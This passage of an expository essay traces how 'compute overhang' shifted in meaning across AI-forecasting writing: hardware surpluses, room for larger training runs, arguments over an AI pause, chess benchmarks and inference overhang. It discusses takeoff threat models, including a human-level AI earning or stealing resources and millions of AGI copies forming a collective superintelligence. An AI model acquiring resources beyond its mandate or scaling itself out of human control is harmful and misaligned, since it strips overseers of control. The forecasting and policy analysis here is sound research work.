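The participant then imagined an AI in 2030 that runs on $100 million of hardware. If that hardware can run ten copies, the overhang is again nine. A government with $100 billion to spend on hardware could multiply the overhang by a thousand, and programmers who made the software more efficient could multiply it by another thousand. The participant concluded that developers might increase the overhang a millionfold in two years or less, even if the AI did not improve itself.

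But this calculation mixes several kinds of surplus. The original hardware can run ten copies, a thousand times as much hardware can run 10,000, and a thousandfold gain in efficiency brings the total to ten million. Only the nine spare copies on the original hardware could start on the first day, without anyone buying or inventing anything. The rest depend on whether a government will pay for more hardware and whether programmers can make the software more efficient.

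Somebody asked why programmers would not have found most of the savings before the AI reached human level. The participant answered that developers usually get a program to work first and make it fast later, and recalled database queries that had gone from impossibly slow to taking a few seconds. But the participant conceded that the savings might not exist if the last step towards human-level AI was to connect several systems that people had already spent years improving.

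Another comment on *Superintelligence 6* raised the same doubt about Bostrom's own examples. The commenter asked why an AI that can read very fast would reach human level without having already read most of the internet, and why the project wouldn't already be using a lot of hardware if hardware is cheap and helpful. Developers would presumably take any improvement they could get, and neither reading the internet nor adding hardware seems to require human-level intelligence.

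Someone suggested in reply that the ability to use the resources might itself arrive suddenly. AI below human level might be unable to read at all, or the right algorithm might be so unlike earlier methods that it does nothing useful until it is complete. The same person acknowledged that the sudden jump would then need its own explanation, which the overhang can't provide. A second suggestion was that a human-level AI could earn or steal resources that its makers lacked, but this would matter much more for "9 men in a basement" than for a project with a government's money.

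The objection has held up well for content. Developers now train language models on a large part of the public internet, so the models learn from the text while they are becoming capable, much as the commenter expected. The second half of Bostrom's condition could still be met, because a model can be trained on a text without learning everything useful in it.

The objection is weaker for hardware, because developers can use the machines that trained a model to run many copies of it afterwards. A model that reads the internet early has less to gain from it later, but chips are as useful after training as before.

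Another comment on *Superintelligence 6* described overhangs as "one-off events" and concluded that the case for a fast takeoff had to rest on a huge increase in effort. To test how much extra effort achieves, the organiser looked at renewable energy, where public funding rose steeply around 1980 after an oil crisis, and found surprisingly little relationship between funding and progress. Another participant countered with genome sequencing, where costs fell rapidly after the Human Genome Project brought in more money, so the evidence from the two examples was inconclusive.

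### AI Impacts' definition of 2018

AI Impacts published its short page on hardware overhang on 16 July 2018 and updated it the next day. The page is unsigned, but the reading group's organiser had a link to AI Impacts. In *Superintelligence 27* (2015), a later post in the series, the organiser mentioned having studied hardware progress "lately, at AI Impacts".

AI Impacts dropped most of the theory that Bostrom had built around the term. Its definition requires only that enough hardware to run "many powerful AI systems" exists by the time somebody develops the software. It leaves out recalcitrance, the speed of thought and self-improvement, so someone who doubts that an AI could rapidly improve itself can still expect a hardware overhang in this sense. The only consequence AI Impacts mentioned was that having many systems at once "might amplify the impact of the arrival of human-level AI".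 In *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, devrandom (2024) preferred AI Impacts' definition and believed that it matched the original use. It is closer to the use in Shulman and Sandberg's paper than to the use in *Hard Takeoff*.

Many cases lie between this and the alternative that AI Impacts described, in which hardware is still expensive and the first systems are rare. If there is enough hardware for five copies, for example, the systems are neither numerous nor unique. Also, one description is about how much hardware exists and the other is about what it costs. Hardware can be both plentiful and expensive if the owners of powerful AI bid against each other for it, as Bostrom expected them to.

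AI Impacts also did not say how many systems count as "many". Twenty extra researchers would make little difference to a large company, but twenty million would outnumber the workforce of most countries.

The definition also does not specify whose hardware it is. AI Impacts wrote of hardware that people can divert to AI, but the developer of the software may own very little of it. If the world has enough hardware for 10,000 copies and the developer owns 1 per cent, the developer can run 100. Running the other 9,900 would require other owners to sell or rent out their machines, or somebody to take them.

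The time the diversion takes also matters. A company can reassign its own machines quickly, but other owners may have contracts with customers, and some chips may not suit the new software. If the developer starts with 100 copies and finds room for another 100 every month, it will need more than eight years to reach 10,000. This would meet the definition of a hardware overhang, but there would be no sudden jump. Bostrom had gone further by distinguishing hardware a project could rent at once from hardware that would become expensive or take years to build.

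LessWrong's definition of a computing overhang, by contrast, is about more efficient algorithms. If manufacturers double the world's stock of suitable chips in the year before somebody writes the software, the overhang doubles in AI Impacts' sense but doesn't change in LessWrong's, because the algorithms use each chip no more efficiently than before. If researchers instead halve the number of chips that each copy needs, the overhang grows in both senses.

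## How did it come to mean room for bigger training runs, and a case against a pause?

For Bostrom and AI Impacts, an overhang meant that the hardware for advanced AI already existed but the software did not. In 2020 OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model it had built mainly by training an existing kind of program on a far larger scale. Some readers took this to suggest that software was no longer what was missing, and that companies could get much more capable AI whenever they chose to pay for larger training runs. Over the next three years, "compute overhang" increasingly came to mean this room for larger runs. By 2023 people were also using the term to argue against a pause in AI development, saying that the room would keep growing while nobody was allowed to use it.

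### Andy Jones and the billion-dollar model

In *Are we in an AI overhang?* (2020), a LessWrong post, the machine-learning researcher Andy Jones wrote that an overhang exists when people have long been able to build transformative AI but "no-one's realised it's possible". Once someone does realise, the resulting AI is far more capable than everyone expected. Jones feared that the world was already in this position, and predicted that GPT-3 would trigger projects a hundred times larger at companies such as Google and Facebook, with timelines of months.

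Jones estimated that GPT-3's training compute cost about $5 million and guessed that labour added another $10 million. Google, Amazon and Microsoft were each spending about $20 billion a year on research and development and another $20 billion on capital projects, which Jones rounded to $100 billion in all. At GPT-3's prices, a hundred times the compute would cost $500 million. Jones thought a large company could plausibly spend $1 billion or more on such a project as soon as executives stopped thinking of language models as blue-sky research. Waymo, the self-driving car company, was already raising $2 billion at a time for a technology that was further from the market.

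Compute could also become much cheaper. The $5 million estimate assumed data-centre chips at $10,000 each, which works out at about $1,000 per petaflop/s-day (a quadrillion calculations a second for a day). On paper, a $1,000 gaming card could supply the same amount for $25. Jones doubted that anyone could get the full fortyfold saving, because somebody would then have built GPT-3 much sooner. Still, Jones thought $1 billion might buy a model a thousand times larger than GPT-3. If that model was clearly better than people at a wide range of work, Jones saw room for another thousandfold increase, to about $1 trillion, though perhaps only governments could pay for it.

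Jones considered several other things that might hold companies back. Earlier research suggested that the gains from larger runs would break down at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, only about twice the compute that $5 million bought at the higher price. Jones suspected a misunderstanding, and developers have since gone far past that point and still seen gains.

The supply of chips was a more serious problem. By Jones's figures, GPT-3 needed about 500 chips for a year, or 1 per cent of what the chip company Nvidia sold to data centres in a quarter. A run a hundred times larger would take a whole quarter's sales, and three companies attempting one at the same time would take nine months' worth. Jones acknowledged that manufacturers could hardly raise production within months. AI Impacts had written about existing machines that could switch to AI, whereas the companies Jones described had the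 money but would have to wait for many of the chips.

A commenter asked why Google, where researchers had invented the design behind GPT-3, hadn't already trained such a model in private. The commenter suggested that developers may need to train a model with 100 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, before they can learn how to train one with a trillion. Gwern, a writer on AI, answered that Google and other rivals did not believe in the "scaling hypothesis", the idea that simple designs become very capable if developers train them with enough compute. Gwern thought Google's own AI group was too practical to gamble on this, while its sister laboratory DeepMind expected to reach AGI by reproducing the human brain module by module. Gwern argued that the rivals lacked "the courage of their convictions", even though the sums involved were trivial next to those for other large scientific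 projects.

Nine months later, nobody had announced a run anywhere near a hundred times the size of GPT-3. Jones conceded that events had fallen well short of the fears in the post, and that other people had reacted to GPT-3 much less strongly than Jones had. Jones still believed that companies could afford vastly larger projects, but had found it much harder than expected to persuade the people who controlled the budgets. So the surplus of money was probably real, but companies were slow to use it because they had to change their minds, one by one, about what was worth paying for.

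### What did Sam Altman mean?

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), an essay by the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, used the idea to argue that it would be safer to build AGI soon. Altman compared early and late arrivals of AGI, followed by slow or fast takeoffs, and wrote that many people at OpenAI thought an early arrival with a slow takeoff was safest. One reason was that he expected an early arrival to make a slow takeoff more likely, "due to less of a compute overhang". He didn't define the term, and readers of a copy on LessWrong, *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), disagreed about what he meant.

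One reader thought Altman had it backwards, because if AGI came very soon, developers would still have plenty of room to use more compute. For example, if they could quickly raise $100 billion for a training run and AGI needed only a $1 billion run, it would arrive early, and they could then train something a hundred times larger. If AGI needed a $100 billion run, it would arrive later, when they had no room left to scale up.

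Another reader was "pretty sure" that Altman was thinking of the hardware needed to run an AGI. If people delayed work on AGI for ten years, computers would improve so much that an AGI could probably run on a small cluster or even a laptop. This is close to what Sandberg had argued in 2010, and on this reading Altman's claim makes sense. So an early AGI can leave a lot of room for larger training runs but very little for running extra copies.

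The first reader accepted the argument but found the wording confusing, because "ten years" could mean that researchers keep working and need ten years to build AGI, or that they stop for ten years and then build it almost immediately. Hardware improves in both cases, but researchers improve their methods and learn from larger models during those years only in the first. Altman's argument for building AGI early is not enough by itself to establish what would happen after a deliberate pause.

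Readers also doubted Altman's motives. One wouldn't have been surprised if the argument merely rationalised what he wanted to do anyway, and thought that OpenAI's release of ChatGPT had made coordination between companies harder. Another asked why someone worried about a compute overhang would raise money for chip factories. *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety* makes the same objection at greater length. Its author later commented that the post had "aged quite well", since OpenAI had secured up to $1.5 trillion in compute deals in 2025.

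The objection is strong if Altman meant the number of copies of an AI that the world's hardware could run, because new factories increase that number. It is weaker if he meant room for larger training runs, because a company that trains on new chips as soon as it gets them leaves no surplus. But Altman's argument only works with the first meaning.

The best defence one reader could find came from Paul Christiano, who thought that a year of safety work shortly before AGI was worth much more than a year of it now, because researchers would have better models to study and the risks would be more obvious. If faster progress takes away one year now but slows progress later by half a year, and later years are worth twice as much, the two effects cancel out. Altman could use this argument to defend speeding up, but Christiano thought that faster progress had probably changed from helpful to harmful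 around the time of GPT-3, so he did not think it was still good by 2023.

### A proposed standard

In March 2023, Zach Stein-Perlman's *Taboo “compute overhang”* advised people to avoid the term or define it. It also proposed a standard meaning, in which the size of a compute overhang depends on how far "the largest training runs could quickly be scaled up". In a reply to a comment, he argued that how much hardware a laboratory uses, and how much it could use if it wanted to, matter more for forecasts and decisions than the global supply.

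This makes an overhang a matter of degree. If the largest run uses 10,000 chips and its developer could assemble 100,000 within a few months, the overhang is a factor of ten. Jones's argument fits the definition well, but Shulman and Sandberg's does not, because a developer that already uses every chip it can get for its largest run has no overhang in Stein-Perlman's sense, even if those chips could later run many copies of the resulting AGI.

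A commenter pointed out that the proposal had little to do with takeoff, Bostrom's subject, and suggested distinguishing a "pre-AGI" compute overhang from a "post-AGI" one. A pre-AGI overhang exists to the degree that researchers could invent an algorithm that leads to AGI before developers have scaled up training runs as far as they quickly can. Existing methods might need only obvious changes and less effort than a Manhattan Project, or people might still need an important insight that they have a realistic chance of finding.

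The post-AGI overhang concerns how much the first AGI could improve on the methods people used to build it. The commenter first described this as a gap between two amounts of compute, but corrected the definition after Stein-Perlman asked what the second amount was. In the corrected version, the compute stays the same and the gap is in intelligence. For example, if the first AGI took 100,000 chips to train, its post-AGI overhang is the difference in intelligence between it and the best system it could soon design for the same 100,000 chips.

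The commenter thought it "quite straightforward" that an earlier AGI would have a smaller overhang of this kind, and thought Altman might have meant this. The smaller overhang isn't obvious, because an AGI built early, with cruder methods, could have more room for improvement than one built after another ten years of research.

In September 2023, Stein-Perlman's *Cruxes for overhang*, written for AI Impacts, described an overhang as the extent to which leading laboratories could quickly improve their systems if they wanted to "and were allowed to". The companies Jones described had lacked only the will. Adding the condition about permission made the term useful in an argument about regulation.

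### The case against a pause

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. That September the AI researcher Nora Belrose set out a broad case against such proposals in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023). Part of the case is about overhangs and rests on five premises:

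1. A pause or cap holds the largest training runs below the size they would otherwise have reached.
2. Chips and methods keep improving in the meantime.
3. The cap ends suddenly, or developers find a way around it.
4. Developers then quickly catch up with where they would have been.
5. Catching up quickly is more dangerous than the steady progress it replaces.

Even if all five are true, they only show that a pause does less good than it seems to. To conclude that it does harm, one must also believe that the danger of the catch-up outweighs whatever the pause achieved. *Against “argument from overhang risk”*, written in August 2023 and published in May 2024, objects that people often don't make clear which of these conclusions they are defending. It recommends assuming, until somebody has looked at the details, that the direct effect of a pause is larger than its side effects.

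The cap is easier to enforce if it is set higher. Stein-Perlman noted that a government can monitor training runs of more than 10²⁶ calculations much more easily than all runs of more than 10²⁰, and that any threshold gets harder to enforce as the world's supply of compute grows. Belrose expected illegal laboratories to train their models on hardware in other countries, and the least cautious researchers to take jobs with foreign companies.

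She also assumed that some countries would not take part and that AI there would keep improving, though more slowly. This weakens the overhang argument, because if foreign laboratories keep building larger models, people can learn from those models during the pause. When the pause ends, AI at the companies that took part may improve suddenly, but the most advanced AI in the world will make a smaller jump than if every country had paused.

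### Would chips and methods keep improving?

Belrose observed that most proposals for a pause, including the open letter, did not cover research on chips. She thought such research would be politically hard to stop because graphics chips have many other uses. Between 2006 and 2021, the amount of computing a dollar bought on these chips doubled every 2.5 years. At that rate, it would grow 16-fold in a ten-year pause and 256-fold in twenty years. Better chips would also make existing models more capable during the pause, because a model gives better answers when it has the computing power to generate many ideas, compare them and check its work.

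Over the six-month pause proposed in the open letter, the same rate gives an improvement of only about 15 per cent. Better methods matter more over such a short time. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance has halved about every eight months. Together, the two trends would make a training run at the same price about twice as effective after six months. That would not be a dramatic jump, so the argument is much stronger against a pause of several years than against one of six months.

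All these figures assume that progress continues at the usual pace. Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts doubted that it would during a pause, because AI companies are among the main buyers of graphics chips and the only buyers of some specialised ones. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* extends the point to almost everything AI progress depends on. It predicts that companies would spend less on chip research, new factories and better training methods, and that fewer people would enter the field. Carlsmith also expects methods to improve more slowly if a pause leaves researchers with less compute for experiments.

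A commenter objected that Nvidia made chips for video games before it made them for AI, and that people would want more and more chips to run existing models. Nvidia now earns most of its revenue from data centres, which weakens the point about games but strengthens the one about existing models, because data centres need chips to serve users as well as to train new models. Another commenter thought that manufacturers were limited mainly by their supply chains and expertise, so a fall in demand would make less difference. It seems likely that a cap on training would slow the improvement of chips without stopping it.

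### Would the cap end suddenly?

A cap might expire on a fixed date, the government might repeal it, or a court might find it illegal. Stein-Perlman also mentioned the possibility of a "Sputnik moment", in which a rival country's success alarms the government into lifting the cap. He concluded that anyone who designs a cap should plan how it will end. He preferred a cap that rises gradually, or a rule that requires safety audits, to a cap that disappears after a while.

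Heninger thought that a sudden and complete end to a ban was unlikely, since governments find it easier to pass regulations than to repeal them. The coalition that won the ban will still exist when it is about to expire, while the industry that opposes it will probably have less money and influence. Governments also tend to replace bans with other rules. In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences called a temporary halt to experiments with recombinant DNA, in which biologists combine genetic material from different sources. Biologists followed it, and after a conference at Asilomar in 1975 they resumed their work under strict guidelines. Some guidelines have since become looser, but the rules are still stricter than they were before the halt.

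Belrose drew the opposite conclusion from the politics. She argued that as countries outside the pause caught up, pressure to lift it would grow, and a careful schedule for ending it would be hard to keep. She added that even a gradual end would not fully solve the problem, because the hardware developers could legally use would still improve faster than it would have without a pause.

That is true, but the two endings differ greatly. Suppose chips become 16 times better value during a ten-year pause. If the government lifts the cap all at once, developers can use the entire gain immediately. If it releases the gain in equal proportional steps over five years, while chips continue to improve, the hardware that a given budget can legally buy grows about 2.3-fold a year. That is faster than the usual 1.3-fold, but it gives researchers and regulators five years to react.

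### Would developers catch up?

Stein-Perlman compared two simple models of what happens when a laboratory stops training larger models and later resumes. In one, the laboratory returns to an underlying curve of progress as soon as it can. In the other, it resumes at its old rate, so a three-year pause leaves it three years behind from then on. He thought the truth was somewhere in between but did not know where.

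To find out, he suggested asking how good a model trained in 2018 with as much compute as GPT-4 would have been. If it would have been nearly as good as GPT-4, compute matters most, and a laboratory with enough chips can catch up quickly. If it would have been much worse, the laboratory also needs several years' worth of better methods, which it would have to find during the pause or afterwards.

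Stein-Perlman also expected a run of 10²⁸ calculations to go better if the same laboratory had gained practice by completing one of 10²⁷ a year earlier, much as the commenter on Jones's post had suspected in 2020. New models also help a laboratory make further progress, because they bring in revenue and investors, attract researchers, help those researchers with their work and produce useful data about how people use AI. A laboratory loses some of these benefits during a pause, so he considered complete catch-up even less realistic than the simple model suggests.

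The two models also have different implications for a company that pauses on its own. The company can later regain its lead if laboratories return to the underlying curve, but loses it for good if they resume at the old rate. Someone who warns both that the company would lose its lead and that a huge jump would follow the pause is relying on conflicting assumptions.

*Against “argument from overhang risk”* adds that many of the steps must happen in sequence, so working through the backlog may take nearly as long as it would have without the pause. The author pointed to the 2023 chip shortage as evidence that several bottlenecks would remain. A commenter thought the shortage was evidence for a jump, because chips would accumulate during a pause. That would happen only if manufacturers kept making chips at the same rate. The author replied that companies that had been cautious about expanding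 during a boom would be more cautious after losing their largest customers' orders.

### Heninger's search for other overhangs

In December 2023 Heninger looked for cases in which an outside event had stopped progress in a technology while an important input kept improving. He used 21 case studies by AI Impacts and a database with 135 entries, and examined several hundred graphs in all. He was looking for a clear trend, then a pause, then rapid growth back to the trend.

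The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry, and apart from a new record in 1947 it did not really resume until 1963. Meanwhile engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft, but private buyers could hardly get them before airliners began to use them in 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record for the first time, and speeds rose very quickly for two years, though not quite to the old trend. Then progress stopped again. Heninger added that few people put much money into land speed records, and that somebody might have put a jet engine in a car sooner if the records had been more important.

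Optical cables fit the expected shape better, with a pause followed by growth that fully caught up with the trend. But the pause happened because engineers had to make three changes at once to get from the third generation of cables to the fourth, while most other generations had needed only one. Particle accelerators also advanced in bursts, as physicists exhausted one design and moved on to the next. These cases show that progress can be uneven, but they are weak evidence about what happens when a government lifts a ban.

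The United States did lift a ban when it ended Prohibition in 1933. Industry had improved a lot since 1920, and other countries had kept making alcohol, so American producers might have been able to make it much more cheaply as soon as it was legal. Heninger could not find comparable prices from before and after, but Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which does not suggest a sudden fall in cost.

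Heninger also considered what people expect from nuclear power. Reactors were getting steadily cheaper in the 1960s until stricter safety rules reversed the trend. Supporters of nuclear power hope that lighter rules would cut construction costs to a tenth of their current level, roughly what they were in the 1960s. Heninger thought that if supporters believed in a full return to the old trend, they should expect reactors to become a million times cheaper, which they don't. However, this is evidence about what people expect, and they may expect less only because concrete and steel cannot become a million times cheaper.

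A reader of the AI Impacts post on LessWrong proposed another example. A naval treaty between the great powers restricted warship building until 1936, while aircraft kept improving. After the United States entered the Second World War, its fleet of aircraft carriers grew about eightfold by 1945, if each small carrier counts as 30 per cent of a large one. Heninger looked into this and found a similar pattern for the American navy, and perhaps for the Italian one, but not for the other great powers. An expert on naval history then convinced him that the data were unreliable. Another reader noted that the United States had built so many carriers because it was at war. That seems the better explanation, since a navy at war would have expanded rapidly even without a treaty.

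The same reader who proposed the example made the better point that "overhang does not mean catch up." A technology could grow unusually fast after a pause without ever returning to its old trend, and the fast growth alone might be dangerous. By this weaker standard, the land speed record counts as an example.

Heninger's search also includes fewer relevant cases than its size suggests. Most of the several hundred graphs show technologies that no outside event ever stopped, so they could not have shown the kind of overhang he was looking for. In very few cases did inputs improve during a ban that later ended completely. AI may also depend more directly on one input than most technologies do. Heninger thought a hardware overhang was plausible and worth considering, but that after a temporary ban AI progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate, if it resumed at all.

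### Is a fast catch-up more dangerous?

Belrose feared a sudden jump mainly because safety researchers learn by trial and error. If each AI system is only a little more capable than the last, they can find its faults, correct them and use it to help test the next one. After a sudden jump, they might face a system much more capable than any they had studied. During a pause, they could test their ideas only on models like GPT-4. Belrose compared this to the years before GPT-3, when in her view researchers had achieved very little because they had no capable models to study. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because researchers would still have GPT-4 during a pause, which is much more than they had in 2019.

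Stein-Perlman agreed that time is most valuable shortly before AI becomes very dangerous, when researchers have more powerful models and a clearer idea of what they are dealing with. Smooth progress would also help governments prepare. But how much of this time a pause would take away depends on how far away the danger is and how completely developers catch up afterwards.

Suppose AI developers would build dangerous models in five years without a pause. If they stop for three years and then need one year to catch up completely, the dangerous models still arrive in year five, and researchers have had only two years with improving models rather than five. If progress resumes at its old rate after the pause, the dangerous models arrive in year eight. Researchers then get five years with improving models, plus three years during the pause to study the existing ones.

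However, if the dangerous models were only two years away, a three-year pause would delay them even if developers caught up completely. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* makes this point and adds that a quick catch-up does the most harm when it is much faster than the last stage of progress would otherwise have been. If that stage would have lasted about two years, and developers need two years to work through the backlog, researchers have as much time as they would have had without a pause. The author doubts that developers could use up a large overhang within months.

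### The defenders' best reply

Several readers of that post replied that the critics were imagining the wrong policy. A pause on all AI research might well reduce investment in everything, they said, but the only pause that governments are likely to adopt is a cap on the largest training runs. Companies would still sell their existing models and buy chips to run them, and researchers and hobbyists would keep improving methods on smaller models. One reader estimated that such a cap would leave "90% of the problem with overhang", and added that it would let new companies catch up with the leaders, so more companies would be ready to race when it ended.

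Another reader estimated the effect of a three-year pause. If Nvidia released three new generations of chips, each four times better than the last, $1 billion would buy 64 times as much compute. Equal progress in methods would raise the gain to 4,096 times. If the amount companies were willing to spend also doubled every year, the largest training run after the pause could be about 32,000 times as large as the last one before it.

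These numbers are too high, since Nvidia has released a new generation of gaming cards only about every two years. On Belrose's slower trend, hardware would improve about 2.3-fold in three years. If the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months, methods would improve about 23-fold in that time. With the same eightfold increase in budgets, the first run after the pause could still be about 400 times as effective as the last one before it.

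Even if a weaker market for chips and a lack of practice reduced that to 40, it would be a big step to take at once. The argument could therefore hold even if developers didn't return all the way to the old trend, as long as the cap left most other work alone and then ended abruptly. But it also assumes an eightfold increase in budgets, and investors may not commit eight times as much money to a kind of project that has been illegal for three years.

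The reply is much weaker against other ways of slowing AI down. Stein-Perlman noted that the argument clearly doesn't apply to policies that make compute more expensive or slow the spread of ideas, because these reduce what developers could do as well as what they actually do. One commenter preferred to delay chip factories, because language models seemed to be reaching their limits anyway, so a cap on training them would hardly help. The commenter argued that if a large factory opens five years late, its owners can't make up the lost time nearly as quickly as programmers could.

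## How was the word extended to algorithms, inference and data?

Critics of a pause counted better methods among the things that would build up while a government limited training. *Measuring hardware overhang* (hippke, 2020) had already used chess to try to measure how much performance better methods can get out of old machines. It was posted on LessWrong in August 2020, nine days after Jones's post there about GPT-3.

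### A world champion's strength on a 1994 desktop

IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was a supercomputer with 30 processors and 480 purpose-built chess chips. Its program was simple by later standards, and most of its strength came from computing power. hippke wanted to know how much of that power a better program would have needed.

The better program was Stockfish 8, one of the strongest chess programs that don't rely on neural networks. To imitate slower computers, hippke limited the number of positions Stockfish could search in a game. Stockfish then played 10,000 simulated matches against slowed-down versions of itself and against older programs, which gave hippke an Elo rating (the standard measure of playing strength) for each speed. hippke used old benchmarks to match each speed to a processor and a year.

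With about 100,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second), roughly the speed of a 2019 machine, Stockfish had a rating of about 3,400. Its rating fell to Kasparov's level, 2,850, at 68 MIPS. An Intel 486 processor from 1994 ran at 70 MIPS, so with the right program, an ordinary desktop computer could have played at Kasparov's level three years before Deep Blue beat him. hippke estimated the overhang at slightly more than ten years of hardware progress, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in computing power. The conversion to years could be off by up to two years, and the estimates of computing power by up to 50 per cent, but neither error would change the result much.

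The figures also imply that, if processor speed were all that mattered, the 2019 machine could run nearly 1,500 copies of Stockfish at once, each as strong as Kasparov. But according to a comment under *Measuring hardware overhang*, the test gave Stockfish a gigabyte of memory, which was almost unheard of on a 486. At a gigabyte each, 1,500 copies would need about 1.5 terabytes.

hippke expected future algorithms to get 100 to 1,000 times more out of today's hardware too. Chess is thin evidence for that. Even within chess, the gap narrowed on the still older 386 computers, because no program can do much on a very slow machine. Leela Chess Zero, which uses a neural network as most modern AI does, needed about twice as much computing power as Stockfish to reach a rating of 3,000 on a 1990s Pentium. Some larger networks wouldn't run on old machines at all. hippke added that if AGI depends on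 a new kind of chip, the existing stock of hardware may be useless to it, and that nobody could run a self-driving car on an Atari "no matter how good the algorithms".

It is also unclear whether newer programs are better in general or only better suited to newer computers. *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021) proposed testing this by running Fritz, the 1995 computer champion, and a recent version of Stockfish on old and new hardware. If adaptation explained all the progress, a new program would be no better than an old one on an old machine. hippke's result on the 486 suggests that adaptation explains only part of the progress.

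The chess case is weakest as evidence for a sudden jump. Stockfish 8 came out in 2016, 22 years after the 486 in hippke's comparison. There was a large overhang in 1994, in the sense that much better programs were possible, but programmers found the improvements one after another and used each as they found it. Nobody could have measured the overhang in 1994, because measuring it requires the better program.

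### "Algorithmic overhang"

hippke called the gap a "hardware overhang" in the title and a "software overhang" near the end. Both names make some sense, because the hardware is what people have too much of and the software is what they could improve.

The earliest known post with "algorithmic overhang" in its title, *Prediction we are in an algorithmic overhang*, already had this problem. Its author, probably writing in autumn 2021, had heard that a respected figure in the AI industry privately believed better algorithms were what the field lacked. The author deliberately left out technical details, since the post was mainly meant to record a prediction. Asked how likely its claims were, the author answered "at least 10%".

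A commenter pointed out that other people called the same situation a hardware overhang. "One could justify either terminology, but clearly not both", the commenter wrote, and suggested "hardware-ahead-of-algorithms overhang" as a clearer name. The author agreed and used it in the reply. Bostrom's similarly named "algorithm overhang" of 2014 refers to algorithms that exist before there is a system to use them, whereas the 2021 post describes hardware that exists before the algorithms to use it.

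Another reader doubted that there was any surplus. The reader argued that a computer has about as many transistors as a brain has neurons, but each neuron has 1,000 to 100,000 connections and each transistor perhaps ten, so the brain has 100 to 10,000 times as many connections. However, this count leaves out the computer's speed, which Yudkowsky had stressed in *Hard Takeoff*. It shows only how much an estimate of an algorithmic overhang depends on what one assumes the brain is doing.

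### Many copies from one training run

*Measuring hardware overhang* also contains an early version of what people now call an inference overhang. Because training a neural network takes more compute than running it, hippke thought that an AGI, once built, might run on many comparatively slow machines.

The gap exists because developers train a model on far more text than one copy could produce in a reasonable time. Meta trained Llama 3, for example, on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). At 40 tokens a second, a single copy would need about 12,000 years to write that much. To train on that much text in months, Meta had to use thousands of chips at once, and it still has those chips after training ends.

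Unlike Shulman and Sandberg's surplus, this one doesn't need years to build up. It can't be used until the model exists, which happens when the training run ends.

A commenter discussing Stein-Perlman's 2023 post for AI Impacts thought that "a lot of what is meant by 'overhang' is inference". The reply on AI Impacts agreed that people had used the word to mean that inference is cheap, but less commonly than before. It added that cheap inference was still worth noticing, because a single training run could produce a level of capability nobody had before, and anyone with a copy of the model could then run lots of it.

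In April 2024 devrandom brought this meaning back, in the post that preferred AI Impacts' 2018 definition to newer ones such as Stein-Perlman's. The post predicts that if developers reach AGI with something like a language model, the hardware that trained it will be able to run millions of copies at the same time. The calculation uses the version of Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters:

- Meta trained it on a cluster of about 24,000 Nvidia H100 chips.
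- One H100 can generate about 2,000 tokens a second.
- A useful copy needs about 40 tokens a second, so one chip can run 2,000 / 40 = 50 copies.
- The cluster can therefore run 50 × 24,000 = 1.2 million copies.

An earlier version of the post gave 1.6 million, because devrandom had divided by 30 in one place and written 40 in another. A commenter estimated that humans think at about 9 tokens a second. At that speed, the same chips could run more than five million copies.

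All this assumes that the ratio of training compute to running compute will be about the same for an AGI. If an AGI could learn from much less data, its developers might train it on a smaller cluster, which could then run fewer copies. devrandom thought this unlikely because people also learn from a lot of data. Twenty years of sensory input at 10 million bits a second comes to about 6,000 trillion bits, about 25 times the size of Llama 3's training text. A commenter expected the ratio to grow with the size of the model, which would allow even more copies.

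*Estimating the relationship between algorithmic improvement and labor production* also reaches a large number, but starts from a guess that the human brain performs about 10¹⁴ operations a second. An AI as efficient as the brain could then run ten copies on one H100. If the chip rents for $2 an hour, each copy would cost 20 cents an hour. The whole industry's current chip production would be enough for tens of millions of copies, whereas devrandom's figure is for a single company's cluster.

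### Would a million copies fit, and would they add up?

The most damaging objection in the comments concerned memory. All copies of a model can share its parameters, but each copy also needs working memory for what it has read and written so far. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so if it runs 50 copies, each can have at most 1.6 gigabytes, and less once the parameters are loaded. The commenter imagined a larger model that needs a terabyte of working memory per copy, in which case the whole cluster of 24,000 chips would have room for fewer than 2,000 copies.

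Another commenter thought this exaggerated the problem, because AI companies charged only three to five times as much for text their models wrote as for text they read. The first replied that such prices reflect an average customer, who asks short questions. GPT-4 Turbo, a leading model at the time, cost about $1.25 to read as much text as it could hold, and $0.03 to write a thousand tokens. An assistant that rereads a long project at every step therefore quickly becomes expensive. So the cluster might well run a million copies that answer quick questions, but far fewer that each work on a separate long project, and the second kind would matter more for a takeoff.

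People also disagreed about what a million copies could achieve. devrandom expected them to form what Bostrom called a "collective superintelligence", a group that far outperforms humans although no member does. He or she argued that the copies would cooperate better than people because they are identical, so anything one learns through further training can go to all of them. Someone objected that a hundred thousand copies of GPT-4 did not add up to anything like a GPT-7, and expected copies of an AGI to be more like a large organisation, which gets more done than one person but isn't much smarter. Others worried that identical copies would share blind spots.

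People also argued at length about whether copies can share what they learn. Training a model on one task often makes it worse at others, so a developer may not be able to merge the lessons of a million copies that have each specialised. One person pointed out in reply that developers already combine updates from thousands of chips whenever they train a large model. The copies could send difficult examples to a central group of a few thousand chips, which would keep training the model and send out new versions. devrandom thought one update an hour might be enough. This seems workable for general lessons, but it doesn't settle whether a million specialists would do better than a million identical generalists.

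A further objection was that a million or so extra workers might not change much in a world of 8 billion people. devrandom replied that most people are busy keeping civilisation going, while the copies could all work on improving AI. AI researchers are a better comparison than the whole population. The leading AI companies employ thousands of them, so a million more would be an enormous addition even if badly coordinated, though the copies would also need chips for their experiments.

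devrandom saw two ways the overhang could turn out smaller. A new approach might need smaller training clusters. Or developers might first reach AGI by having many weaker models work together, in which case each AGI would take up much more hardware and there would be room for fewer of them. The post recommends trying this deliberately, since it would bring AGI earlier but leave less of a surplus when it came.

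### More computation for each task

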